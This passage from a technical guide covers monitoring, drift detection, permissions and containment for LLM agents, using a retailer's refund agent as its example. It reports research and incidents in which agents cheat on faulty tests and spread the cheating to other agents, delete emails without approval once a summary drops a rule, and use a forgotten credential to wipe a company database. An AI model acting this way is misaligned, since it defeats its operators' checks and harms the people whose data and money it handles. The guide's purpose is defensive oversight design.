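where π is the share of runs with a violation, d is the share of those that the monitor flags, and f is the share of safe runs that it flags. When violations are rare, f matters most. Catching all 100 violations would raise the precision only to 7.9%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 14%. The true value of f is also uncertain, because the test had only 34 safe runs. Its 95% confidence interval, from 5% to 27%, corresponds to a precision between about 16% and 3%.

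Computer security teams have had a problem with false alarms for decades. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), only about 0.01% of daily alerts in one large operation were linked to true attacks. People who see that many false alarms may stop reading alerts carefully.

Tests of agent monitors seldom show how many false alarms to expect when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets in eleven evaluations. In their own experiments, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of only 7.6% when 2% of runs were attacks. Precision was 11.7% when the harmless runs were all ordinary and 3.9% when they looked suspicious. The retailer's test set should therefore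 include honest but awkward cases, such as a customer who confuses two orders.

### Choosing a threshold

An operator can derive the threshold from the costs of the two possible errors. Let F be the cost of interrupting a run that would have stayed safe, and M the cost of allowing a violation that an interruption would have prevented. If the estimated risk is p, interrupting costs (1 − p)F on average and carrying on costs pM. Interrupting is cheaper when

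p > F / (F + M)

If an interruption costs the retailer $10 in staff time and goodwill, and a leak costs $30, the threshold is 25%. At that threshold, the monitor in the three-state chain leaves the agent alone at a risk of 17% and intervenes at 67%. If a leak costs $190, the threshold is 5%, and the monitor interrupts every run at the first step. In that case, the retailer would do better to change the agent, for instance by removing medical notes from the order records it can read.

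This formula treats each decision as the last chance to interrupt. In practice the monitor checks again after every step, so it can wait for a somewhat higher risk if a later interruption would work equally well. The formula also depends on an accurate p. A chain learned from tasks designed to provoke violations will overstate the risk in ordinary use, so the operator should check the chain's predictions against labelled runs from normal operation.

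At the rates in the table above, the monitor prevents at most 95 violations and causes 1,165 needless interruptions. It is worth having only if preventing one violation matters more than avoiding about 12 false alarms. That is easily true for a deleted database, but probably not for a curt reply.

When costs are hard to put in dollars, an alternative described in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) is to catch as many violations as possible while keeping false alarms within a fixed limit. A threshold that meets the limit overall may still exceed it for one kind of task. For example, customers with complicated returns could face most of the interruptions.

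Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, show how to set such a threshold from labelled runs. If a candidate threshold flags k of n safe runs, and the budget is a share ε of safe runs, the operator chooses the most sensitive threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 199 safe runs and a false alarm budget of 5%, the threshold may flag at most 9 of them. With 19 safe runs, it may flag none. The extra 1 in the calculation allows for the limited sample. The method keeps the false alarm rate within the budget on average if new runs resemble the labelled ones. If the agent's behaviour later drifts, the operator has to set the threshold again.

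The false-alarm budget has to apply to whole runs, not single checks, because a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of steps will flag about 18% of safe 20-step runs if its errors are independent.

Staff time often limits how many runs a monitor can flag. If the retailer handles 10,000 requests a month and its managers can review 100 alarms, it can flag about 1% of runs. Because precision is low when failures are rare, Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for review. The retailer could leave blocking to its fixed rules and use the risk score to choose which 100 conversations its managers read.

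## Detecting drift across many runs

Suppose the refund agent starts escalating 6% of refund requests to staff, up from 4%. Escalation is an acceptable outcome, so the rule monitor raises no alarm, and a predictive monitor has no violation to predict.

To detect the change, the retailer chooses a few measures tied to the specification and records their values for the accepted version. It works out how much those values vary when nothing has changed, tests whether values from a later period differ by more than that, and if so, looks for the cause.

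### Choosing measures

Rates are the easiest measures to interpret. The retailer can track the share of requests that end in a refund, a denial or an escalation, and the share of refunds that the rule monitor blocked at the first attempt. But a steady rate can hide changes that cancel out. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications, but for different reasons. The refund agent could keep granting 40% of requests while paying more weak claims and denying more sound ones.

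The mix of tool calls can reveal a change in how the agent works. Suppose order lookups, refunds and emails made up 50%, 20% and 30% of its calls in the baseline, and 40%, 30% and 30% last week. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two such mixes, P and Q, are by comparing each with their average, M:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The result here is 0.011, which looks small on a scale from 0 to 1 even though the share of refunds has risen by half. Whether it is evidence of drift depends on the amount of data. An unchanged agent would produce about 0.007 on average with 100 independent calls in each period, and about 0.0007 with 1,000.

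The mix doesn't record order, so an agent that pays before checking has the same mix as one that checks first. Edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one series of calls into another, does reflect order. But a harmless repeat scores the same as a skipped check, because "lookup, refund, email" is one edit away from both "lookup, lookup, refund, email" and "refund, email". The retailer already has a rule against skipping the check, so edit distance is more useful for finding changes that nobody wrote a rule for.

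Claude Code's order of actions changed during its decline in spring 2026. According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 session files and found that the agent had moved from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms the two describe match closely.

The retailer can also compare the wording of replies. A common measure divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words in both. "Your refund is approved" and "Your refund is not approved" score 0.8, while "Your refund is approved" and "We have sent your money back" score 0.11. The score also depends on what customers write. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, slightly rewording the prompts reduced the average similarity of gpt-4o-mini's answers from 0.89 to 0.63 at temperature zero.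 Using a second model to compare meanings handles paraphrases better, but an update to that model can look like a change in the agent.

### Measuring ordinary variation

The baseline has to include the variation between repeated runs of the same agent, which is large. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran six coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks, at two temperature settings. The share of tasks an agent solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation was about 1.5 points for some agents. With a standard deviation that large, two runs of an unchanged agent will differ by more than 3 points about one time in six.

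Results on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), runs of one business-software task scored from 0 to 0.679 despite starting from the same state. For *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each of six agent-and-model pairings 52 times on one machine-learning task. Scores typically varied more between runs of a single pairing than between the pairings' averages, and telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

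Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, proposes two checks on a drift test. The operator first compares two samples from the same version of the agent, which should show no difference beyond noise. The operator then makes a change of known size and confirms that the test detects it. The retailer could do this by instructing a test copy of the agent to escalate a few more cases. When a later test finds no drift, the operator should report how large a change the test could have missed.

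If a model grades the replies, its inconsistency adds noise. In Kaplan's tests on two small models, most of the noise came from the model under test, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. The judge accounted for a larger share of the noise in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026). Grading the same recorded runs three times gave standard deviations of 0.79 points for one model and 0.95 for another, while rerunning the agents gave 0.70 and 1.21. An operator should therefore measure both sources of noise.

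Repeating or rewording a test question also adds less evidence than asking a new one. Kaplan wrote six versions of each of 30 questions but treated the 30 questions as the independent units. If answers to versions of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 180 answers provide only as much evidence as 180/(1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 51, independent answers.

### Live requests and fixed test tasks

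A change in the mix of customer requests can look like a change in the agent. Suppose the agent escalates 2% of simple requests and 10% of complicated ones, and three quarters of requests are simple. The overall rate is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10%, or 4%. If half the requests are complicated after the holidays, the rate rises to 6% even though the agent treats each kind of request as before.

The overall rate can also stay the same when the agent's behaviour changes. If the agent's rates rise to 3% for simple requests and 13% for the others, while simple requests grow to 90% of the total, the overall rate is still 4%. The retailer can check for both problems by calculating the rate for each kind of request and applying those rates to the baseline's mix.

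This works only for differences between customers that the retailer has recorded. The retailer should therefore also run the agent regularly on a fixed set of test requests, using a copy of the order database that it resets each time.

| Live requests | Fixed test tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | The agent or its model has changed |
| Changed | Unchanged | Customers, live data or the agent's memory have changed, or the tests omit the affected cases |
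| Unchanged | Changed | The change affects cases that are rare in practice, or the test copy or its grader has changed |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Any change is too small for this amount of data |

On fixed tasks, the retailer can count how often the old and new versions choose different types of outcome, such as a refund and an escalation. *RADE* (2026) defines this share as

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

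where g is the outcome a version chooses for request x. Because agents are random, D will be above zero even when the two versions are identical. If the agent escalates a borderline request half the time, two of its own runs will disagree half the time. The retailer should therefore compare D with the disagreement between two sets of runs by the old version. D also misses changes within one type of outcome, such as refunds of the wrong amount.

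Fixed tasks are useful only if they resemble real use. The Claude Code bug that discarded earlier reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so short, uninterrupted tests would have missed it. Artificial test material can also give a false sign of drift. In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) first found that an agent lost some of its distinctive character in very long contexts, but those contexts were one passage repeated. With varied text, Tanner found no measurable change up to 150,000 tokens.

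The tests should also use the same reasoning setting as the live agent. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers did not shift until more than three quarters of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. An operator that tests with reasoning on and later turns it down to save money could expose drift that its tests missed.

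### How many runs a test needs

To compare two periods of equal size, the retailer can use the standard formula for the number of runs needed in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real change, at 80%. For a rise from 4% to 6%, n is about 1,860. The last column of the table assumes 10,000 requests a month.

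| Change in rate | Runs needed per period | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds granted, 40% to 60% | 95 | Under a day |
| Escalations, 4% to 6% | 1,860 | 6 days |
| Escalations, 4% to 5% | 6,740 | 20 days |
| Skipped checks, 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 10 weeks |

If the baseline is so large that the retailer effectively knows the old rate, about 850 new runs are enough to detect the rise from 4% to 6%. Rare violations still take far too long to detect this way, which is another reason to check every refund against the order rule.

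### Testing again and again

A monitoring dashboard usually repeats its test every day. If nothing has changed, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 30 independent tests have a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of at least one false alarm in a month. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a common practice of repeating a 5% test on a rolling window whenever a new result arrives, and found that it raised an alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

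The retailer could divide the 5% by 30 and run each daily test at the 0.17% level. This keeps the monthly chance of a false alarm below 5% but roughly doubles the number of runs needed to detect a given change.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, instead adds up evidence from one run to the next. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page and describes the trade-off between false alarms and delay in detecting a change. To look for a rise from 4% to 6%, the software starts a total at zero and updates it after every run:

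- escalated run: add ln(0.06/0.04) = +0.405
- any other run: add ln(0.94/0.96) = −0.021

If the total falls below zero, the software resets it to zero. About 19 ordinary runs cancel out one escalated run, so at a 4% escalation rate the total tends to fall and keeps returning to zero. At 6%, it rises by about 0.0045 per run on average.

Suppose the retailer sets the alarm at a total of 5. By standard approximations, a false alarm would occur about once in 40,000 runs, or every four months. The test would detect a rise to 6% after about 900 runs, or three days. Raising the alarm level by 0.7 would double the time between false alarms and delay detection by about 150 more runs. These figures assume that the baseline rate is exactly 4% and that runs are independent. A bad batch of kettles would violate the second assumption by producing a cluster of similar complaints.

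A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Some newer tests limit the chance of this ever happening, no matter how often the operator looks at the results. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The software starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 after an escalated run, and multiplies it by 0.979 after any other run. If the true rate is 4%, the average multiplier is

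0.04 × 1.5 + 0.96 × 0.979 = 1

so the stake has no tendency to grow. A result called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the stake ever reaching 1/α is at most α. Raising the alarm at 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole life of the test. *E-valuator* (2025) applies the same bound within a single run, to decide after each step whether the run is failing.

The CUSUM adds the logarithms of 1.5 and 0.979, but unlike the CUSUM, this test never resets. After 10,000 runs at 4%, the stake would be so small that reaching 20 would take more than 9,000 runs at 6%. Li's monitor reduces such losses by basing the size of each bet on earlier results. The retailer could also start a new test each month, but the 5% limit would then apply to each month separately.

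Combining all measures into one score can hide a real change. Li found that a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop in quality confined to one topic, while separate monitors for each topic did. Each extra measure adds another chance of a false alarm, so the retailer should track a few important measures separately and divide its false alarm budget among them.

### The Agent Stability Index

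The Agent Stability Index is a widely cited attempt to combine many measures into one score. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposed it in January 2026 for multi-agent systems. Its twelve measures are divided into four groups of three, and each is scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index averages the measures in each group, then combines the averages using a weight for each group.

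| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; stability of written reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool usage | 0.25 | Choice of tools; order of calls; values passed to tools |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Rate of agreement; messages needed to hand over a task; whether agents keep to their roles |
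| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of answers; new kinds of error; rate of human intervention |

The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The software then calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

The list is a useful reminder of what an operator could measure, but the alarm rule is weak. An agent that escalates 4% of requests has a 44% chance of escalating none of its first 20, so the baseline could easily record a rate of zero. The averaging also hides severe changes. If the score for human intervention fell from 1 to 0 while every other score stayed at 1, the index would be 0.93. If all three tool measures fell to 0 instead, it would be exactly 0.75, still not low enough to raise an alarm. The coordination measures, which make up a quarter of the index, don't apply to a refund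 agent working alone.

Rath reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and that task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. These numbers come from 847 simulated workflows, so they depend on the simulation's assumptions and don't measure how often real agents drift, though people often repeat them as if they described deployed agents. Rath also reports three times as many human interventions in systems with low scores, but this comparison is partly circular because the intervention rate is one of the twelve measures that make up the score.

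Other proposed measures also lack validation. In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) measure how strongly each message in a conversation influences the next. They acknowledge that they haven't yet measured their method's false alarm rate or detection delay.

### Rules lost in summaries

Experiments with real models give better evidence of how behaviour changes during long sessions. When a conversation nears the maximum length a model can process, the software running the agent usually has a model summarise the older part, then discards the original. The summary may omit a rule the agent had been following.

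In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, followed by routine work and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while its original text was in the context. After the software summarised the conversation, models broke the rule in 30% of sessions. In a wider set of summarised sessions, the violation rate was 0% when the summary included the rule and 38% when it left the rule out.

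In a smaller test with three models, the effect of summarising depended on where the rule was. Summarising caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions, because the software kept that message intact. When the rule came from a user's message, violations rose by 50 percentage points. The refund agent's $200 limit would therefore probably survive summarising, but a manager's message to hold the refund on order 5512 until the courier replied might not.

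*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in an agent that was told to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without approval. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before summarising, but deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions afterwards. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced this to 13. In wider tests, summaries kept only about 17% of such instructions. Keeping the instructions in a separate list and adding them back after each summary raised this to over 90%.

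Stronger models also omit rules from their summaries, but at very different rates. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 of the three rules, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries kept 81% of users' instructions, but lost 6% of those about what to build and 36% of those about how to work.

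Task success is a poor measure of this problem. In the same study, among the models that summarised often enough to judge, the two with the largest context windows scored almost the same when they summarised earlier and more often. The cheating in those runs began before the first summary, so the lost rules didn't explain it.

A rule lost during one run can cause a violation, and the agent's behaviour drifts if such runs become more common. Suppose 10% of the refund agent's conversations are long enough to need a summary, and 30% of those then break a rule, which is 3% of all runs. If customers start writing longer messages and the share of long conversations doubles, the violation rate rises to 6% even though the configuration manifest is unchanged. The retailer should compare runs with and without summaries.

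### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also change their behaviour after seeing other agents' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents, using six frontier models, solved programming problems. One test in each problem was faulty, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

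In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams whose members could read each other's earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. When Vaid controlled what the agents saw, adding one accepted cheat to an otherwise honest record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% with one model and from 17% to 58% with another.

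Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where nobody marked any work as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents cut the cheating rate after three rounds from 30% to 12%.

The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the rates don't predict what would happen at a refund desk. But the experiments show that behaviour can shift sharply even when the model and instructions stay the same, and tests on an isolated agent would miss this. If the refund agent can read notes on how other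 agents settled their cases, some of the fixed test tasks should contain such notes, including bad ones.

The effect also depended on what carried over to the next task. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. Starting a new conversation may therefore remove much of the effect, as long as the shared record doesn't carry it over.

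### Slow drift and moving baselines

Many dashboards compare each week with the one before, which works for sudden changes but can miss slow ones. Suppose the escalation rate starts at 4% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. With about 2,300 requests a week, random variation alone typically produces a difference of 0.6 points between two weeks, so the weekly comparison will almost never detect the rise. After 20 weeks, the rate has reached 6%, and a comparison with the original week would show a difference about three times as large as random variation typically produces.

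The retailer should therefore keep the accepted version's baseline fixed and use the previous week only as an additional comparison. When changes in products, policies or customers make the baseline outdated, the owner of the specification should review a sample of recent runs and approve a new one. If software updates the baseline automatically, nobody decides whether the new behaviour is acceptable.

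### Finding the cause

Before changing the agent, the retailer should check whether the measurement has changed. If a model grades the replies, an update to that model can lower the scores of an agent that works as well as before. Li's remedy is a fixed set of replies that people have already graded. The current grading model regrades some of them at regular intervals, and since the replies and human grades never change, any shift in the model's grades must come from the model. The method identified the cause in all 60 runs when Li replaced the grading model with another version, and in 110 of 120 when Li gave it a stricter prompt.

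The retailer can then break the results down by type of request, conversation length and date, and check when the change began against the dates in its configuration manifests. Timing alone can mislead when several changes overlap. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic restored the earlier reasoning setting on April 7, but the caching bug lasted until April 10, and the instruction to keep replies short applied from April 16 to 20. Users could have kept complaining after the first fix even though it had worked.

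A staged rollback gives stronger evidence. The retailer sends half of its new requests, chosen at random, to the current configuration and the other half to a copy with one change reversed. Both halves come from the same mix of customers over the same period. If the escalation rate is 6% in the first group and 4% in the second, the reversed change is probably responsible, and restoring it should raise the rate again. The comparison takes about 3,720 requests, or 11 days. The fixed test tasks can give an answer sooner if they also show the drift.

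When many changes could have caused the drift, the retailer can reverse half of them and then keep halving the group that contains the cause. This finds one harmful change among eight in three tests, but it can fail when changes cause harm only in combination. Anthropic's instruction to keep replies short, combined with other changes to the instructions, reduced coding quality. The company measured the instruction's effect by removing lines and rerunning a broader set of tests. Anthropic now plans to release risky changes gradually so it can compare the old and new versions before every user has the new one.

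Some causes lie outside the retailer's control. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses in August and early September 2025 and would not have appeared in any customer's manifest. The retailer may be able to request an older dated version of a model, but it cannot roll back the provider's servers. If the escalation rate stays at 6% after the retailer reverses every recorded change, and the customers and the judge are the same as before, the most likely cause is on the provider's side. The retailer can then send the provider the fixed tasks that show the change, and decide whether to limit or suspend the agent in the meantime.

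## Issuing permissions and containing agents in each environment

An operator can limit a drifting agent quickly only if it gave the agent narrow, separate permissions. If the refund agent has a separate permission for refunds, the retailer can cut the limit from $200 to $50, or withdraw refunds altogether, while the agent goes on answering questions about orders. If the agent logs in with a manager's password, the retailer has to lock out the manager too in order to stop the agent.

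The retailer can restrict the agent with permissions and containment. A permission works only where a service checks it. Containment limits what the agent can reach or change, whatever it tries to do, so it still helps when a service doesn't check permissions or the agent finds someone else's password.

### How agents usually get their authority

Many agents have far more authority than their work requires. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes the habits that cause this, all of which security teams have tried for decades to stop among human users.

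When a person shares her password with an agent, the service's log records the agent's actions, such as refunds, as hers. This matters most for payments and health records, where a company may have to prove who did what. The problem is hardest to fix for consumers' agents, because the company receiving their requests has little control over how they identify themselves.

Developers also give agents static keys, which are fixed strings that give anyone with a copy access to a service. A static key usually covers everything the service offers, and people often leave it in a configuration file or a log. An agent that exists for two minutes may have a key that works for years. NIST recommends short-lived tokens limited to one service. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting such tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*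 (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines include recommendations for government agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens.

Access is often too broad even when the credentials are sound. A support role might let an employee open any order, but she opens only a few dozen a day, so the harm is limited. An agent with the same role could open every order the retailer has taken. Agents also try several routes to a goal, and according to the August post, even a tightly restricted agent may find a forgotten credential and use it, as the coding agent at PocketOS did.

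### Separate permissions for each environment

A new version of the refund agent starts in a sandbox, an isolated test machine with invented data. It then moves to staging, a test copy of the live system, and finally to production, where it serves customers. The retailer might also let managers run the agent on their laptops to prepare difficult cases, and let it file claims for damaged parcels through a courier's online service. The table gives one possible set of limits.

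| | Test sandbox | Staging | Company production | Manager's laptop | Courier's service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | New test identity for each run | Staging identity | Separate identity for each running copy | The agent's own, linked to the manager | The agent's own, linked to the retailer |
| Data | Invented orders | Realistic orders, fake customers | The current customer's orders | Cases assigned to that manager | One parcel number, photograph and value |
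| Tools | Imitations of lookup, refund and email | Lookup; refunds in a test payment system; email to staff | Lookup, refund, email | Lookup and drafting | File and track a claim |
| Network | Model provider only | Model provider and staging services | Model provider, order database, payment and mail services | The retailer's gateway only | The courier's claims service, through the gateway |
| Spending limit | No real money | No real money | $200 a refund, $10,000 a day | No refunds | No payments; claims up to $200 |
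| Token lifetime | One run, at most 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Approval | For any change to the network list | For any change to the network list | For a third claim in a month or a legal threat | The manager sends every reply | Staff approve each claim at first |
| Conditions for promotion to this environment | Containment has passed its own tests | The agent passes every safety test in every trial | No violations in staging; the owner accepts the baseline | Production version; container tested on company laptops | Production version; the courier accepts the arrangement |

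The other measures in the table work only if each environment has separate identities. If the sandbox and production shared one, a test agent that obtained the address of the real payment service could pay out real money. With separate identities, the payment service rejects the test agent's request.

The daily limit guards against large total losses from refunds that each stay within the $200 limit. At 10,000 requests a month, with 40% ending in refunds that average $50, the retailer normally pays out about $6,700 a day. An agent that started granting every request the $200 maximum would pay out about $67,000 a day. The daily limit would stop it at $10,000, but customers with valid claims would then have to wait for staff to investigate.

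The agent has less authority on a laptop because the retailer controls less of the machine. If the agent runs under the manager's account, it can open her files and act in her name. The retailer can restrict what its agent sends to the courier, but the courier decides what the agent may do there. The courier also needs its own reasons to accept the agent, which a trust credential can provide.

A clean record in staging justifies only a cautious start in production. If the agent completes 1,000 independent runs without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the 95% upper confidence bound, roughly 3 divided by the number of runs), which would mean 30 violations a month. The retailer could begin with 5% of requests and a $50 limit, and raise both as evidence accumulates. It should also tie the production grant to the configuration manifest's identifier, so that an agent with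 edited instructions has to go through staging again.

### One refund, from identity to decision

Suppose the production agent has looked up order 5512 and proposes to refund $60 for the broken kettle. Several existing standards can together determine whether the payment goes ahead.

The agent's process must first prove which software it is without using a stored password. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for identifying running software, and SPIRE is a program that implements it. SPIRE checks properties of the process, such as the machine and cloud account it runs on, and issues a short-lived certificate identifying it as the production refund agent. As Otsuka and colleagues note, the certificate identifies only the process, so it stays valid even if a customer persuades the agent to issue an improper refund.

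The agent's software sends the certificate to an authorisation server and requests an access token, using the OAuth 2.0 standard. The token is a signed statement that names the agent, expires after five minutes, and is valid only at the payment service, so the order database would reject it. The software can attach the token to the agent's calls without showing it to the model, which keeps the token out of the model's context and replies.

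Anyone who steals a plain token can use it. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension, prevents this by linking the token to a key pair. The agent's software keeps the private key, and the token contains a digest of the public key. With each request, the software signs a short statement containing the time, the address it is calling and a digest of the token. The payment service checks that the signature matches the key identified in the token. A thief who copies the token from a log cannot produce the signature, though one who takes over the agent's process can. The signed statement does not cover the body of the request, which contains the amount, so the amount needs a separate check.

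Permissions in OAuth tokens are traditionally short labels, such as "refunds", that don't specify an order or an amount. Rich Authorization Requests, another extension, let the software ask for one refund of at most $60 on order 5512. This narrower grant is useful only if the authorisation server checks the request against the order record. Otherwise, an agent that mistakenly tried to refund $160 would request a $160 token and get it.

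Finally, the tool gateway queries a policy service to check whether this agent may refund $60 on this order now. AuthZEN, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, standardises the format of this query, so the retailer can change its policy service without rewriting every tool. The policy service uses current facts, including today's total and any earlier refund on the order. If the retailer cut the limit to $50 a minute ago, the gateway blocks the payment even though the agent's token still allows $60. The rule monitor also runs at the gateway and checks that the agent opened the order first.

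All of these checks can pass even when the refund is a mistake, for example because the kettle arrived intact or the customer broke it herself. The standards establish that the right software is requesting an action it is allowed to take, but they don't cover the evidence needed to decide whether it should take that action.

### Authority that shrinks when an agent delegates

The refund agent might ask a second agent to check the customer's photograph of the kettle. If the refund agent passed on its own token, the second agent could issue refunds too, and the payment log would attribute them to the refund agent. The second agent should instead get a token in its own name that only allows it to read that photograph and expires after two minutes.

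Otsuka and colleagues state the general rule that every handover must narrow the set of permitted actions. They find that OAuth works well for one handover but has no standard way to carry and check authority along a longer chain. A draft specification called Transaction Tokens is meant to help by passing the details of the original authorisation from one service or agent to the next.

Narrowing each grant is not enough to protect a budget. If an agent has $600 to settle a batch of complaints and gives each of four helpers a $200 limit, each helper has less authority than the agent, but together they can spend $800. The agent therefore has to divide the budget among its helpers, though it can give all of them the same permission to read a photograph.

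*Agent Contracts* turns this into a rule that the sum of the delegated budgets must not exceed the parent's budget. The paper's motivating case is a research system in which two agents got stuck asking each other for clarification. They ran for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. To divide a budget B among several agents, the software can hold back a reserve R and share out the remainder in proportion to the expected difficulty of each task, w:

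bⱼ = (wⱼ / Σw) × (B − R)

With 100,000 tokens, a 10% reserve and weights of 4, 3 and 2, three agents get 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000 tokens. Tokens an agent doesn't use return to a shared pool.

The researchers tested delegation with three agents that researched a topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report, within a total budget of 100,000 tokens. Across 50 topics, the delegated budgets never exceeded the total, as expected, because the software enforces that limit when it hands out the budgets. But one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software halted it.

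The overrun happened because the software gets the token count for a model call only after the call ends, so it can refuse the next call but cannot interrupt the current one. The 16,000 extra tokens also exceed the 10% to 15% reserve that the paper describes as typical, so the group could have exceeded its total if the other agents had used their full shares. An operator can reduce this risk by capping the length of each model reply and starting a call only if the remaining budget covers the worst case.

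Refund budgets are easier to enforce because the gateway receives the amount before it pays. It should subtract the amount from the budget before sending the payment and restore it if the payment fails. If it subtracted the amount only afterwards, two helpers could both spend the same last $100.

Budgets can also reduce the quality of the work. In a separate test on 70 programming problems, agents with a token budget and at most three rounds of revision used 90% fewer tokens than agents with no budget and up to six rounds. They solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0%. The difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

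### What containment adds

Containment limits what an agent can reach even if all of its permissions are wrong. A common method is to run the agent in a container, where the operating system gives a process its own restricted set of files, memory and processor time, so it cannot open the rest of the disk. Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, and a flaw in that core can let a program escape. A virtual machine runs its own copy of the operating system, which separates programs more strongly but uses more resources.

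Network limits work best as an allowlist, where the gateway blocks every address the operator has not listed. Reversible writes give the operator time to undo an action. For example, the retailer could hold each refund for 30 minutes before sending it to the payment company, and have the database mark records as deleted instead of erasing them.

| Measure | Failures it stops | Failures it leaves |
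|---|---|---|
| Permission checked at the tool | A $500 refund; use of a tool the agent was never granted | A wrong refund under $200; harm through a service that doesn't check |
| Token tied to a key | Use of a token copied from a log or file | Misuse by the agent's own process |
| Container | Reading or changing other files on the machine | Harm through the agent's own tools; flaws in the shared operating system |
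| Network allowlist | Contact with unlisted machines, even with a working password | Data sent out through a listed service, such as email |
| Reversible write | Permanent loss from a deletion or payment that somebody notices in time | Disclosure of data; mistakes nobody notices in time |
| Daily spending limit | A large total loss | A few wrong refunds every day |

Several of these measures could have prevented the loss of PocketOS's database and backups. Running the agent in a container without the file that held the access token would have kept the token out of reach. The agent could not have used the token if an allowlist had left out the database provider, or if the token had been tied to a key stored elsewhere. Backups that required a different credential would have survived. An operator that relied on only one of these measures would have had to implement it without error.

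A refund agent with three tools and no command line needs less containment than a coding agent. It could still leak data, mainly through email, which the allowlist has to permit. The gateway therefore has to enforce the rule limiting recipients to the email address on the order and the retailer's own domain, because the model cannot change the rule there. A short delay before each email is sent would also give the monitor time to withdraw it.

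### Agents that left their test environments

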